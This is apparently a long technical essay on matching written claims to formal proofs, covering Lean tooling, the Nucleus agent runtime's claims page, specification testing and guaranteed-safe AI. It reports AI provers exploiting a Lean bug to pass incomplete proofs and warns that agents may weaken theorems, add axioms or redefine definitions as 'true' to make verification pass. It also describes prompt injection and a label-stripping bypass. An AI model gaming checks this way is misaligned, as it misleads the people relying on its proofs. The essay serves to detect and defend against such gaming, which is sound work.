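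The site's results also suggest that some invalid proofs are hard for checkers in general, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict. The site runs 36 checkers, some of them variants of each other, on 97 invalid proofs. Most checkers reject nearly all the proofs they attempt, but six accept the same invalid proof. Developers can download the tests and fix their checkers, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a checker has no other bugs.

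### What each check can see

Since overlap matters so much, it makes sense to choose checks by their gaps. The table assumes that people carry out each check properly:

| Check | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Any violation of the specification that the model allows, however rare | A wrong specification, anything the model omits, faults in unverified code |
| Conformance test | Differences between code and model in the runs tried, including some caused by unverified code | Differences in runs nobody tried, mistakes that code and model share |
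| Runtime monitor | Departures from the model in real use, such as worn brakes | Anything its sensors or logs don't record, assumptions nobody listed |
| Human review | Missing requirements, doubtful assumptions, a specification that makes no sense | Slips in long arguments, rare orders of events, beliefs that the reviewer shares with the author |
| Second proof checker | Faults in the first checker or its runtime | A wrong specification or model, faults that both checkers share, a false proof built to pass both |

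The proof for the ticket machine that never prints a ticket is valid, and a second checker will confirm it. If the model lets the machine refuse customers, conformance tests and a monitor won't reveal a fault either. A team could use all four checks and still need to ask the owner of the hall what the machine is for. If the team is instead worried about an untrusted proof, a second checker is easy to run, while a human reader won't get through a million lines.

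## Linking each written claim to a theorem

The owner of the ticket hall will probably never read the theorem about her machine. She reads a sentence in a brochure, such as "this machine can't oversell your hall", and relies on somebody else to check that the proof supports it. That check uses a claim-to-theorem mapping, a maintained record that links each written claim to the theorem that is supposed to support it and to the theorem's assumptions and limits.

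A proof can stop supporting a claim when the system changes, as when the engineers add a refund button, prove nothing about it, and leave the brochure as it is. A claim can also be broader than its theorem from the start. The brochure describes the whole hall, but the theorem covers only one machine, so the claim may be false from the first day if the hall also sells tickets online. Cryspen's status page, for example, claimed too much when it listed a module with a false lemma as fully verified.

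A full record for the ticket machine could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim in plain words | This machine never prints more than 100 tickets |
| Formal statement | For every sequence of button presses, `printed` ≤ 100 |
| Theorem and file | `never_oversells` in `Tickets.lean` |
| Axioms used | Lean's three standard ones |
| Assumptions | The power stays on, presses arrive one at a time, each print command produces one ticket |
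| Not proved | That the machine prints any tickets, or that nobody sells the same seats elsewhere |
| Code covered | The sales program, version 1.4, without the payment module |
| Automatic check | A job that reruns the proof on every change and fails if the theorem is missing, incomplete or altered |

The proof assistant accepts an axiom without proof, so an extra axiom in the list means an additional assumption. The version number lets people check whether the program they installed is the one in the record. Without the automatic check, the record would gradually stop matching the system.

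### The Nucleus claims page

Nucleus is a runtime that allows or blocks AI agents' requests to read files, fetch web pages or run commands. Web pages can contain hidden instructions from an attacker (prompt injection), so Nucleus labels data to track where it came from. Its developers publish their guarantees in Nucleus' *Verified Claims*, a page with nine entries. Each gives the claim in plain English, a formal statement or a description of how the code enforces the claim, the names of the proofs or tests, a paragraph on what they do not prove, and the continuous integration job that runs them.

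That is most of a full record, but it has no separate field for assumptions, some of which appear among the things not proved. Only the ninth entry lists axioms, and no entry identifies the exact version of the code. One of the project's success criteria, according to the wider Nucleus documentation, is a table that links each claim to its proof and to a hash of the code (a fingerprint of the exact text).

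The heading "Proved in" covers several kinds of evidence:

| Claims | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4: how labels combine | Lean theorems; for the first two also Kani, which checks the Rust code on all inputs up to a bound |
| 5: how permissions combine | Kani |
| 6: no action without a prior check | A test that passes only if the compiler rejects a forbidden program |
| 7 and 8: secret or untrusted data can't flow to the wrong place | A compiler test of the same kind for each, with 21 and 22 unit tests |
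| 9: conversion of identities | Lean theorems and randomised tests |

Most people who read "proved" will expect stronger evidence than 21 unit tests. Nucleus' developers name the tests openly, so an attentive reader can tell what the evidence is, but a record that mixes proofs and tests should have a field that states the kind of evidence.

The ninth entry is the most careful. Nucleus turns details from a GitHub identity token into an identifier that may contain only letters, digits, dots, underscores and hyphens. It replaces other characters, so "a/b" and "a-b" both become "a-b", and two different sources can get the same identifier. The developers disclose this in the entry's heading and explain that access decisions use the original details, not the identifier. They also acknowledge that their Lean theorem covers only the step that makes the two texts identical, and that a test covers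 the whole conversion.

### From a theorem about labels to a claim about outputs

The second entry shows how much can lie between a claim and its theorem. It is about an agent that has processed adversarial content, such as a web page with a prompt injection. According to the plain-English claim, "that contamination is permanently recorded on every output derived from it", and nothing can remove it without explicit human authorisation. The Lean theorems are about `join`, an operation that takes two labels and returns one:

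> join(x, Deterministic) = x
>
> join(OpaqueExternal, x) = OpaqueExternal

`OpaqueExternal` is the label that matters for content from outside. The equations combine labels as if taking the larger of two numbers, with `Deterministic` as the smallest and `OpaqueExternal` as the largest. Any mixture that includes `OpaqueExternal` content is therefore labeled `OpaqueExternal`.

To get from the equations to the claim, we can follow the data. Suppose the web page has the label `OpaqueExternal`. The agent summarises the page, and the program gives the summary the join of its inputs' labels, which is `OpaqueExternal`. The agent then writes an email from the summary and an address book, and the join is `OpaqueExternal` again. The argument can go on like this for any number of steps. (If the outside content comes second in a join, it also needs the order of the labels not to matter.)

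Each step uses the theorem once. Each step also uses the fact that the program called `join`, and the theorem doesn't include that fact. Consider this program, which is an illustration and not Nucleus' code:

```
page.label    := OpaqueExternal
summary       := summarise(page)
summary.label := Deterministic
```

Both equations are still true, but the summary no longer carries any trace of the attacker's page. To rule out programs like this, the claim needs several facts about the running system:

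| Fact that the claim needs | Evidence on the page |
|---|---|
| The Rust code computes the same `join` as the Lean model | Kani checks of the Rust code |
| Content from an attacker gets the right label when it comes in | None; other entries list correct labelling as not proved |
| Every operation that derives an output joins the labels of all its inputs | The recommended methods update a tracker, but the page describes a route that doesn't |
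| The label stays with the output, even if the agent saves it to a file and another agent reads it next week | None in this entry |
| Only a human can lower the recorded level | A description of the code, which has one reset function that requires human authority |

The third fact is especially awkward for a language model, since nobody can tell which of the texts it has read influenced a particular sentence. Nucleus also records a contamination level for the whole session, which the code never lowers unless a human resets it. The program can then treat everything after the bad web page as contaminated, without tracing what influenced what. This design is sensible, though it causes some false alarms. But the entry supports it with a description of the code, and the plain-English claim isn't limited to one session.

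The entry's list of things not proved covers the possibility that a prompt injection succeeds, but leaves out wrong labels and missing calls to `join`. The first entry does mention labelling, so readers have to combine the two entries.

The theorem by itself supports a narrower sentence: "When Nucleus joins the label for opaque external content with another label, the result is the label for opaque external content." The other facts could each have a separate entry that lists any evidence for them, so a reader would see at once that some have none.

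### Gaps that the page declares, and some that it doesn't

At the end of the page, Nucleus' developers list known gaps and state that the claims hold only for code that goes through the verified layer:

- In more than a hundred places, the code reads files, starts programs or uses the network directly. These operations get a permission check, but a bug there could bypass the policy.
- The runtime offers programmers a shortcut that runs fewer checks than the recommended methods.
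- One system of labels works when the program is compiled and another when it runs, and nothing connects the two at the point where agents use them.

Few projects publish a list of gaps next to their claims, and it makes the page much more useful. But according to the sixth claim, nothing can act through the runtime without first passing a certain check, and the list includes a shortcut that bypasses that check. Each limit belongs in the entry it limits, because anyone who copies the sixth claim into a sales presentation without the list will be repeating a false statement.

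The page also states that code that breaks a verified claim cannot reach the main version, and that 159 Kani checks block faulty changes. Elsewhere in the documentation, Nucleus' developers give the number of checks as 113. They write that each change only has to keep the number of checks from falling, while the full set runs every night. If that is how it works, a change could break a property and stay in the main version until the nightly run. Counting checks would also not reveal that someone had replaced a strong check with a trivial one.

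Another version of the Nucleus documentation reports 297 proofs as of March 2026, all in Verus, a tool the developers have since dropped. A wrong total does little harm by itself, but people will keep mistyping totals or forgetting to update them until a script fills them in from the latest run.

Some claims have no entry at all. The early Nucleus' *Formal Methods Plan* set out to prove three laws about a function ν, which tightens a policy when it combines access to private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. One of the laws was monotonicity:

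> if x ≤ y, then ν(x) ≤ ν(y)

Monotonicity means that if policy x is at least as strict as policy y, it remains so after ν adjusts both. The proof work found a counterexample in which y triggers the extra approval rule and x doesn't, which leaves y with a restriction that x lacks. Nucleus' developers rightly report this as a success for the proofs, but their theory chapter still calls ν "a monotone function". The properties listed there are that ν never loosens a policy and that applying it a second time changes nothing more. The writer may therefore have meant that ν only tightens policies, but a mathematician will read the sentence as the law that the project disproved.

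The documentation also opens with the aim of making silent damage by a hijacked agent "provably impossible by construction". None of the nine entries contains a claim that strong, and the early plan explicitly excluded a full refinement proof from Rust to Lean and any proof about isolation by the operating system. A mapping covers only the sentences that someone enters in it. A simple remedy would be a script that searches the website and documentation for words such as "proved", "verified" and "impossible", and fails if a sentence containing one doesn't cite an entry.

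### Does the theorem exist?

Mathematicians who formalise long proofs in Lean have to keep a readable text consistent with a large body of code, and many use Patrick Massot's leanblueprint to do this. A blueprint is the mathematical text with tags added. *Lean Blueprint for STIR Verification* explains the tags using Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes. One tag names the Lean theorem, `euclid_inf_primes`, another marks it as finished, and a third points to the definition of a prime that the statement uses. The software uses these tags to draw a graph that shows how the statements and definitions depend on each other and which are finished. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) describes how Terence Tao and others used such a graph to formalise the proof of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, so that people who didn't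 know the whole argument could work on single lemmas. The paper proposes similar graphs for claims in ordinary documents.

The simplest check on a blueprint is the command `checkdecls`, which confirms that every Lean name in the text exists in the code. Heurter (2025), in *Can't manage to build dependency graph in Leanblueprint*, asks for help after this check stopped the build of his bachelor's thesis with the message that a theorem "is missing". Renaming or deleting a theorem breaks the link in the same way, and the check catches it within minutes.

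But a person can still tag an unfinished theorem as finished. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) includes upkeep rules for this, such as removing the tag when a proof becomes incomplete again and looking for Lean theorems that have no entry in the text. *LeanArchitect* (2026), by Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, presents a tool that automates part of this work. People write the English statement beside the theorem in the Lean file, and the tool takes the status and dependencies from the Lean code, which prevents mistyped status tags. Someone can still edit the theorem without updating the English statement.

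A finished theorem may also fail to match the written claim. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) warns that a node marked complete can link to a weakened substitute, or to a helper theorem that takes unproved results as hypotheses. The project runs a script that searches the names and statements of finished theorems for suspicious word stems, and the comments beside them for the marker "Unfaithful". A match stops the build unless the theorem is on a list of exceptions, and a mathematician decides whether the flagged hypothesis is acceptable. This works well for weakenings that the programmer knew about and labelled, but it won't find one that nobody noticed.

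### Is the proof complete?

Lean programmers write `sorry` where a proof is still missing, and Lean then accepts the theorem with a warning. The editor shows blue double check marks next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, the marks appear even if the theorem relies on another one that contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that the theorem and its dependencies use, so an incomplete proof anywhere among them shows up as `sorryAx`.

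AI provers have made this check more important. In April 2025 a Lean user noticed that some published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover V2 exploited a bug in an old version of Lean. The bug let a failed search command close the goal with `sorry` without giving a warning. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), summarizes the case and notes that the list of axioms would have exposed the problem.

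The list of axioms can also be misleading. A Lean file can run its own programs while Lean processes it, and in 2023 a user showed that such a program could insert a proof of a false statement without leaving any trace in the list. The usual defence is a separate tool that runs the finished proofs through the kernel again.

### Has the statement changed?

SafeVerify and Comparator, both for Lean, also compare the theorem statements in two files. A trusted person writes the first file, which states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The second contains the same statement with a real proof.

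| | *SafeVerify* | *Comparator* |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Same name, kind and type as in the trusted file | Same statement as in the trusted file |
| Definitions | Same content, unless the trusted file leaves them open | Every definition that the statement uses must match |
| Axioms | The three standard ones, unless the user edits the list | Those on a list that the user sets |
| Proof | Runs the file's contents through the kernel again | Runs the proof through the kernel again, and optionally through nanoda |
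| Hostile code | The user has to compile the files safely | Compiles the files in a sandbox |

The row on definitions matters because changing a definition can change what a statement means without changing its wording. For example, if somebody redefines `printed` as zero, "`printed` ≤ 100" becomes trivially true.

To use Comparator for a claims record, a team could keep the approved statements in a file that ordinary contributors can't edit, and run the comparison on every change to the code. Anyone who wanted to weaken a theorem would then have to change the protected file, and a second person could review that change. The reviewer would have to read only a few lines of statement and definitions, not the proof. *lean eval*, a collection of test problems for Lean provers, has a similar arrangement, in which people who attempt a problem edit only their own files and don't change the statement,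 the settings or the file that connects the two.

Definitions that the trusted file leaves open need more care. *Comparator*'s documentation gives the example of a challenge in which the solver should settle the Riemann hypothesis by filling in "true" or "false", then proving that the hypothesis is equivalent to that answer. A solver can instead fill in "the Riemann hypothesis" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself, which passes every automatic check. The documentation therefore calls for an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge leaves a definition open. Less obviously, if a finished function in the trusted file calls an unfinished one, *SafeVerify* lets the submission change both.

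SafeVerify also doesn't look for instructions that replace a function's logical definition with different compiled code, so a theorem that passes may not describe the program that runs. Neither tool can compare the trusted statement with the English claim. In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow thinks this comparison is much harder for a minor lemma in a preprint than for a famous conjecture, because an average referee would struggle to match the Lean version to the prose. Most claims about software are more like the minor lemma, so they are likely to be hard to check in the same way.

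### How a link fails

The ticket machine can show the main ways in which a link fails. In each row, the brochure still promises that the machine never prints more than 100 tickets:

| Failure | What somebody has actually proved | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened statement | After at most 100 presses, `printed` ≤ 100 | Comparison with an approved statement |
| Impossible hypothesis | If `sold` starts below zero, `printed` ≤ 100 | The same comparison, or a request for an example |
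| Added axiom | The right statement, with the axiom that nobody presses the button more than 100 times | A list of permitted axioms |
| Narrower scope | The right statement, for a machine without the new refund button | A comparison with the installed program |

The weakened statement holds for any machine that prints at most one ticket per press, even if the programmer forgot the limit altogether. Comparison catches it only if the approved statement was strong to begin with. An extreme case comes from a11oy, a little-known AI governance product whose catalogue contains an entry called "replay-hash determinism". The theorem behind it is

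> f x = f x

Every mathematical function gives the same answer to the same question. The theorem doesn't show that a real program does too, since the program could read the clock and give different answers at different times.

In the second row, `sold` is a count and can't be below zero, so the theorem applies to no case. The list of axioms shows no problem because a hypothesis is part of the theorem's statement. Rute mentions an easily overlooked version of this, in which contradictory assumptions are declared somewhere above the theorem. A team can guard against it by asking for a second theorem that gives an example satisfying all the hypotheses.

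The axiom in the third row contradicts the model, which allows any number of presses, so adding it makes every statement provable. Some extra axioms are defensible. Rute would accept one that states an important earlier result too hard to verify in Lean, but he thinks every axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

Narrower scope is the hardest failure to catch from inside the prover, since nothing is wrong with the theorem, its proof or its axioms. The compiler can sometimes help. For the sixth claim, the functions in Nucleus that act on the outside world require a token that only the checking function can create. A test confirms that the compiler rejects a program that tries to make its own token, so the test fails if a programmer accidentally allows other code to create one. The test can't detect code that avoids those functions altogether, which is the subject of the first declared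 gap.

### Assurance cases and avionics

Safety engineers kept records of this sort long before Lean existed. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe or secure enough for a particular use. It starts with one main claim and splits it into smaller and smaller claims until each has evidence, such as a test report, a proof or a training record. Unlike a blueprint, it can include claims that no theorem could support, such as that the staff know how to stop the machine.

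Isabelle/SACM, developed at the University of York, puts assurance cases written in the standard SACM format inside the proof assistant Isabelle. Engineers write claims in ordinary language and link them to definitions and theorems in the same document. Isabelle reports an error if a link's target doesn't exist or a proof no longer works. One of the York group's examples is Tokeneer, a system that controls entry to a secure room. Isabelle checks the theorems and the form of the argument, but people still have to judge whether the smaller claims, as worded, together establish the larger one.

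Aviation has binding rules. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, requires developers to trace each requirement down to the code and tests, and back up again. DO-333, a 2011 supplement, allows formal analysis to replace some reviews and tests, though some testing on the real hardware remains compulsory. Developers who use formal analysis this way must explain why the method is sound, describe and justify every assumption, and trace requirements to the analyses that cover them. If they analyse the source code but want the result to count for the compiled program, they must also show that the compiler preserves the property they proved.

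Tracing in both directions finds gaps that a list of claims can't. An assessor finds requirements without evidence by working down from the requirements, and finds code that no requirement explains by working up from the code. An example of such code is a refund button that somebody added to the ticket machine without telling the people who wrote the proof. Nucleus' page leads from claims to proofs, and its developers had to compile the list of bypassing code separately. Its checks run automatically whenever the code changes, whereas an avionics assessment is slow and paperwork-heavy. A team could combine the two approaches by having a script list every source file that no entry covers.

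### Does a mapping reduce overclaiming?

The documentation for Nucleus, SafeVerify and Comparator gives no measurements of this, and the examples are mixed. a11oy's makers report that their console once presented some arithmetic theorems as theorems about governance and cited proof files that don't exist. They have since relabelled the theorems. An automatic existence check would find the missing files at once but miss the wrong labels. Nucleus has a better record than most projects, but its own list of gaps contradicts its sixth claim.

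A proper study would collect public claims from many projects and ask experts to compare each claim with its theorem, without telling them which projects keep records. Careful teams are more likely to keep records, so an even better study would compare claims from the same projects before and after they started keeping them.

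## Whether the theorem means what the claim says

A claim can have a working link to a complete proof with no suspicious axioms, and the theorem can still mean something other than the claim. Suppose a programming library claims that its function `sort` sorts a list of numbers. The theorem behind the claim is

> for all positions i < j in the output: output[i] ≤ output[j]

In words, the output is in order. That looks like a fair description of sorting, but this program satisfies it:

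```
sort(list):
    return an empty list
```

An empty list has no two positions to compare, so nothing in it can be out of order. A proof checker will correctly accept the proof that it is sorted. Whoever wrote the theorem forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. This is a requirement gap, like the ticket machine that never prints a ticket.

### Why no program can settle it

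A program can compare two formal statements, for example by searching for a proof that each implies the other. But the claim is in English, so somebody would have to formalise it first, and the same question would then arise about that formalisation. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, concludes that no algorithm can ensure that a specification matches what the user meant.

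*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a program to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. She may want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that occurs more than once. Both readings are reasonable, and only she knows which she meant, so faster computers wouldn't help. GPT-4 once wrote a formal specification for the first reading when the task called for the second.

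A user who can't read a formula can still say whether [1, 3, 4] is the answer she wants, and whether an English paraphrase of the theorem matches her request. Such tests can show that a statement is wrong, but they can't prove that it is right.

### Translating the theorem back into English

Mirchev, Costea and colleagues (2024), in *Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models*, describe a tool that repairs a program and its specification until they agree, then translates the specification into English for the developer to inspect. In February 2026 Midspiral, which makes verification tools for AI-written software, announced claimcheck, which automates the inspection too. It works on lemmas in Dafny:

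1. A person or an AI agent writes the lemmas and a list that pairs each English requirement with one lemma.
2. Claimcheck extracts those lemmas from the Dafny file.
3. A small language model, Claude Haiku by default, translates each lemma into English without seeing the requirements.
4. A larger model, Claude Sonnet, compares each translation with its requirement.
5. The tool reports each pair as confirmed or disputed.

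For the sorting theorem, the translation might be "the numbers in the output never decrease". The comparing model should flag a mismatch with the claim "sorts the list", which also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

The translator works from the formula alone, without seeing the requirement, because somebody who has just read "sorts the list" will easily take a formula about order to mean sorting.

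The tool's documentation on Socket's *claimcheck* page reports a test on 36 pairs from five small programs. The developers had deliberately made eight of the lemmas bad, for example by weakening the conclusion or narrowing the scope.

| Version | What the model sees | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Two models | The translator doesn't see the requirement | 104 of 108 (96.3%) |
| One model, one prompt | The prompt asks for a translation first, then a comparison | 31 of 36 (86.1%) |
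| Claude Code, a coding agent | Everything at once | 25 of 36 (69.4%) |

A checker that confirmed every pair would be right about 28 of the 36, or 78%, better than the Claude Code version. The published total for the two-model version doesn't separate missed faults from false alarms. If all four errors were missed faults, the tool missed four of the 24 bad lemmas it checked in three runs, or one in six.

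The results are consistent with hiding the requirement being helpful, but the versions also differed in other ways. The two-model version ran three times rather than once, used a different combination of models, and handled all the pairs in two requests instead of 36. The developers partly attribute Claude Code's low score to its general-purpose instructions. To measure the effect of hiding, somebody would have to repeat the two-model test with the requirement visible and everything else unchanged.

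The hiding may also be incomplete. In the documentation's example, the requirement is that a counter is never negative, and the code passed to the tool includes the lemma's name, `CounterNonNegative`, so the translator can probably guess the requirement. A team could replace such names with neutral ones before the translation. The lemma also assumes a condition called `Inv`, whose definition isn't in the example's input, so the translation would not reveal a mistake in that definition.

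A misreading shared by both models is harder to fix. Suppose the lemma states that the output contains each number in the list exactly once. The translator renders it correctly, and the comparing model, which takes "remove duplicates" to mean the same thing, confirms that the two match. But the user wanted [1, 3, 4]. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026) warns that several AI judges can be "confidently wrong together". A judge from another company may have been trained on much the same text, so it may have some of the same gaps. An example from the user would expose this mistake.

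In July 2026 a related tool, Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck*, had a third verdict, "gap", for an English promise with no corresponding formal statement. Programmers write the promise directly above the formal conditions in the code, so anyone who changes one can see the other.

### Testing a specification by example

A good specification accepts correct pairs of input and output and rejects pairs with an altered output. For `sort`, take the input [3, 1, 3] and three attempts at a specification:

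| Output | In order | In order, with the same values | In order, with each value equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 3] (correct) | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| [3, 1, 3] | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| [ ] | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| [1, 3] | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| [1, 1, 3] | accepts | accepts | rejects |

The original specification rejects only one of the four wrong outputs. The obvious repair, requiring the output to contain the same values as the input, rejects two. Only the last version rejects all four. The example needs a repeated number because with the input [3, 1, 2], a tester could easily miss the difference between the last two versions.

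Lahiri turned this idea into an automatic measurement in 2024. Earlier researchers had run specifications as code, which doesn't work for many statements that begin with "for all". He instead replaces the body of a Dafny function with one fixed input and output, and uses Dafny's verifier to try to prove that the specification holds. The proof should succeed for the correct output and fail for an altered one. The completeness score is the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects, so the three versions above score 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

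He applied the method to a collection of 153 small problems whose specifications came partly from GPT-4 and partly from people. Each problem had three tests, and a script applied up to five random changes to each correct output. The tool managed to check 64 specifications. The collection's creators had labelled each specification wrong, weak or strong, and the scores mostly agreed with their labels. With a few exceptions, strong specifications scored above 0.66 and weak ones below.

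The exceptions show what human reviewers miss. At least three specifications labelled strong were too weak. One was for a function that returns the numbers two lists have in common:

> if x is in the result, then x is in both lists

For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the correct answer is [4, 5], but the specification also accepts [4] or [5] alone, and it scored 0.6. As Lahiri later pointed out, it even accepts the empty list, just as the sorting theorem does. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixes it. Another specification, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that no difference exceed the result, so it would accept one million as the answer for a list of small numbers. The method also exposed three mistakes in the tests, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

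The method had trouble with more than half of the collection, often because Lahiri's script couldn't parse the files correctly. Sometimes the verifier couldn't prove a true statement, such as that 97 is prime, which means trying every smaller number. A score below 1 can also be correct, because some tasks have several right answers and an altered output may be one of them. Random changes to an output may not resemble programmers' mistakes.

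### VeriSpecGen and other recent tools

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, use examples to write specifications as well as test them. Their tool, VeriSpecGen, starts from a description such as "find the most frequent element in a list". A language model splits it into small requirements: the list isn't empty, no other element is more frequent, and a rule decides ties. The model then writes tests for each requirement and drafts a specification in Lean. The draft has a precondition, pre, which says which inputs are allowed, and a postcondition, post, which says which outputs are correct. Lean tries to prove one of these for each test:

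| Test | What Lean tries to prove |
|---|---|
| Correct output y for input x | pre(x) and post(x, y) |
| Wrong output y′ for input x | pre(x) and not post(x, y′) |
| Forbidden input x | not pre(x) |

The tool records which requirement each test belongs to. In the paper's example, the first draft accepted 2 as the answer for [1, 2], although the tie rule excludes it. The failed test belonged to the tie rule, so the model repaired only that part. When a draft passes all the tests, the model looks for new ones that the draft might fail. If Lean can neither prove nor disprove a test, a language model gives a provisional verdict.

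The researchers measured how much each part contributes on a benchmark called VERINA:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checking | 59.0% | 29.3% |
| The model judges and revises its own draft | 72.2% | 27.0% |
| Tests, but no split into requirements | 73.8% | 20.9% |
| Full method without the search for new tests | 81.0% | 48.9% |
| Full method | 86.6% | 50.3% |

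Tests alone were hardly better than self-criticism for the stronger model and made the weaker model worse. The weaker model improved only with the split into requirements, which identifies what to repair. The stronger model got about half of its improvement without the split.

The benchmark judges specifications by hidden tests, which are also just examples, so some of the 86.6% that passed may still be wrong. In this experiment a language model also wrote the program that supplied the expected outputs. If the model misreads the description, the same mistake can appear in the requirements, the outputs and the specification, just as Dubray's payment code and emulator shared a mistake. On a larger set of competition problems, which the researchers used to make training data, the method produced a specification for 6,842 of 11,981, or 57%.

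Another way to find weak specifications is to alter the program instead of its output. *MutDafny* (2025) presents a tool that inserts faults into verified Dafny code and reruns the verifier. If the faulty program still passes, the specification may be too weak. This method requires a finished program and proof, whereas altered outputs can be used to test a specification before anyone has written the code.

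Published specifications often fail such tests. *IronSpec* (2024) tests a specification using automatic checks, altered versions of the specification and small hand-written proofs about examples. Its developers examined 14 specifications, six from real verified systems, and found ten bugs, with at least one in each of those six. Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* reports that random testing flagged about 10% of the human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks as too weak.

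### Hypotheses that can never hold

A theorem of the form "if H, then C" is vacuously true if H never holds, like the one about a ticket machine whose `sold` starts below zero. Unlike the match between a theorem and an English claim, vacuity is a formal question, so a prover can look for an answer in two ways:

- It can try to prove that H is false for every input. If it succeeds, the theorem is vacuous.
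- It can try to prove H for one particular input. If it succeeds, the theorem isn't vacuous.

If both attempts fail, the question stays open until a person suggests an input. One input may not be enough, either. Suppose a function searches for a number in a list that must be in ascending order without repeats, and somebody writes that hypothesis as

> for all positions i ≤ j: list[i] < list[j]

The sign between i and j should be <. When i and j are the same position, the hypothesis H requires a number to be smaller than itself, so H fails for every list except the empty one. A function that always answers "not found" satisfies the resulting theorem, because nothing is in an empty list. A tool that only checks whether some list satisfies H would find no problem, because the empty list does. An engineer should therefore test H on a typical list, such as [1, 3, 5].

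Tests by example can catch an impossible hypothesis only if they check the hypothesis itself. If a test required only a proof of "if pre(x), then post(x, y)", an impossible precondition would pass every time. Ye and colleagues avoid this by requiring a proof of pre(x) *and* post(x, y), so every correct pair for which Lean can prove both is also evidence that the precondition can hold.

A theorem can be trivial because of its conclusion rather than its hypothesis. Mirchev and colleagues point out that a tool built only to make verification succeed could replace every postcondition with "true". They use ordinary tests to exclude such repairs. For a function that returns the position of the first odd number in a list, a test on [2, 3, 4] requires a result of at least 0, which doesn't follow from the postcondition "true".

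Trying to disprove statements can filter out false ones but misses vacuous ones, because they are true. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports that the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover filters out bad statements this way. Claimcheck has a separate verdict for vacuous lemmas, but only in its single-prompt version, which was less accurate overall. It makes more sense to check for vacuity with a prover first.

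### What people still have to read

A reviewer can leave the proof to the proof checker, but has to read the English claim, the formal statement, its hypotheses, the axioms and every definition that the statement uses. Definitions are the easiest to skip. Suppose the repaired sorting theorem reads

> InOrder(output) and SameNumbers(input, output)

An AI agent fails to prove the second part and redefines `SameNumbers` as "true". The theorem's wording hasn't changed, so a translator given only this line will report that the output contains the same numbers as the input. Comparing the definitions, as Comparator does, would catch the change, and so would a test with the empty list.

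*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* warns that agents with access to the proof files may weaken the statement, add an axiom or leave part of the proof unfinished. Its system freezes the statement before the agent starts and checks the result with Comparator. This stops the agent from introducing weaknesses into the statement but doesn't remove any it already had. If somebody freezes the theorem that requires only an ordered output, an agent that must write both the program and the proof has a strong incentive to return an empty list, which is trivially ordered.

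People can also weaken a claim by agreeing to a poor suggestion. Midspiral's lemmafit, a tool for building verified applications with Claude Code, runs claimcheck after the proofs succeed. Its instructions, in Socket's *Generate Guarantees and Run Claimcheck*, tell the agent to respond to a dispute by suggesting a change to the code or the requirement. The user has to agree to the change, but a user in a hurry may accept a weaker requirement to end the dispute. A reviewer should therefore see the old and new requirements side by side.

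Examples can make the reviewer's work easier. Lahiri describes a study of TiCoder, a tool that generates several programs for a request, finds inputs on which they disagree and asks the user which outputs are right. For a request to find the elements shared by two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. With its help, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time, compared with 40% without it. The study was small and tested judgements about code, not theorems, but the same questions would suit a reviewer of formal statements, because a user can see that `sort` shouldn't return the empty list for [3, 1, 3] without knowing any logic.

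## Formal guarantees about AI systems

An AI system that drives a car or gives medical advice is much harder to describe than a sorting function, which is a short program whose purpose fits in one line. The AI system is usually built around a neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set in training. Whether the system does harm depends on roads, bodies and people's decisions. Researchers disagree about how much anyone can usefully prove about such a system.

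### The guaranteed-safe proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, and that its developers should provide a quantitative guarantee. Their proposal has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
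- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The result still has the form "P satisfies R under M", but M is far larger than in any earlier example because it should cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification.

The paper ranks ways of building each part by how much safety they would give if they worked:

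| Part | Weak version | Middling version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Assumptions hidden in the training data | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | The intuitions of human judges | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | Everything that people might want, in every context |
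| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | Automated tests that would cover every input if they ran forever | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for the economy or for human users, so machine learning would have to produce those models. Where nobody can predict what a person will do, the model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must show that the system is safe for each of them. One system can combine strong models of its sensors with weaker models of people. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that social phenomena can't be modelled as rigorously as sensors.

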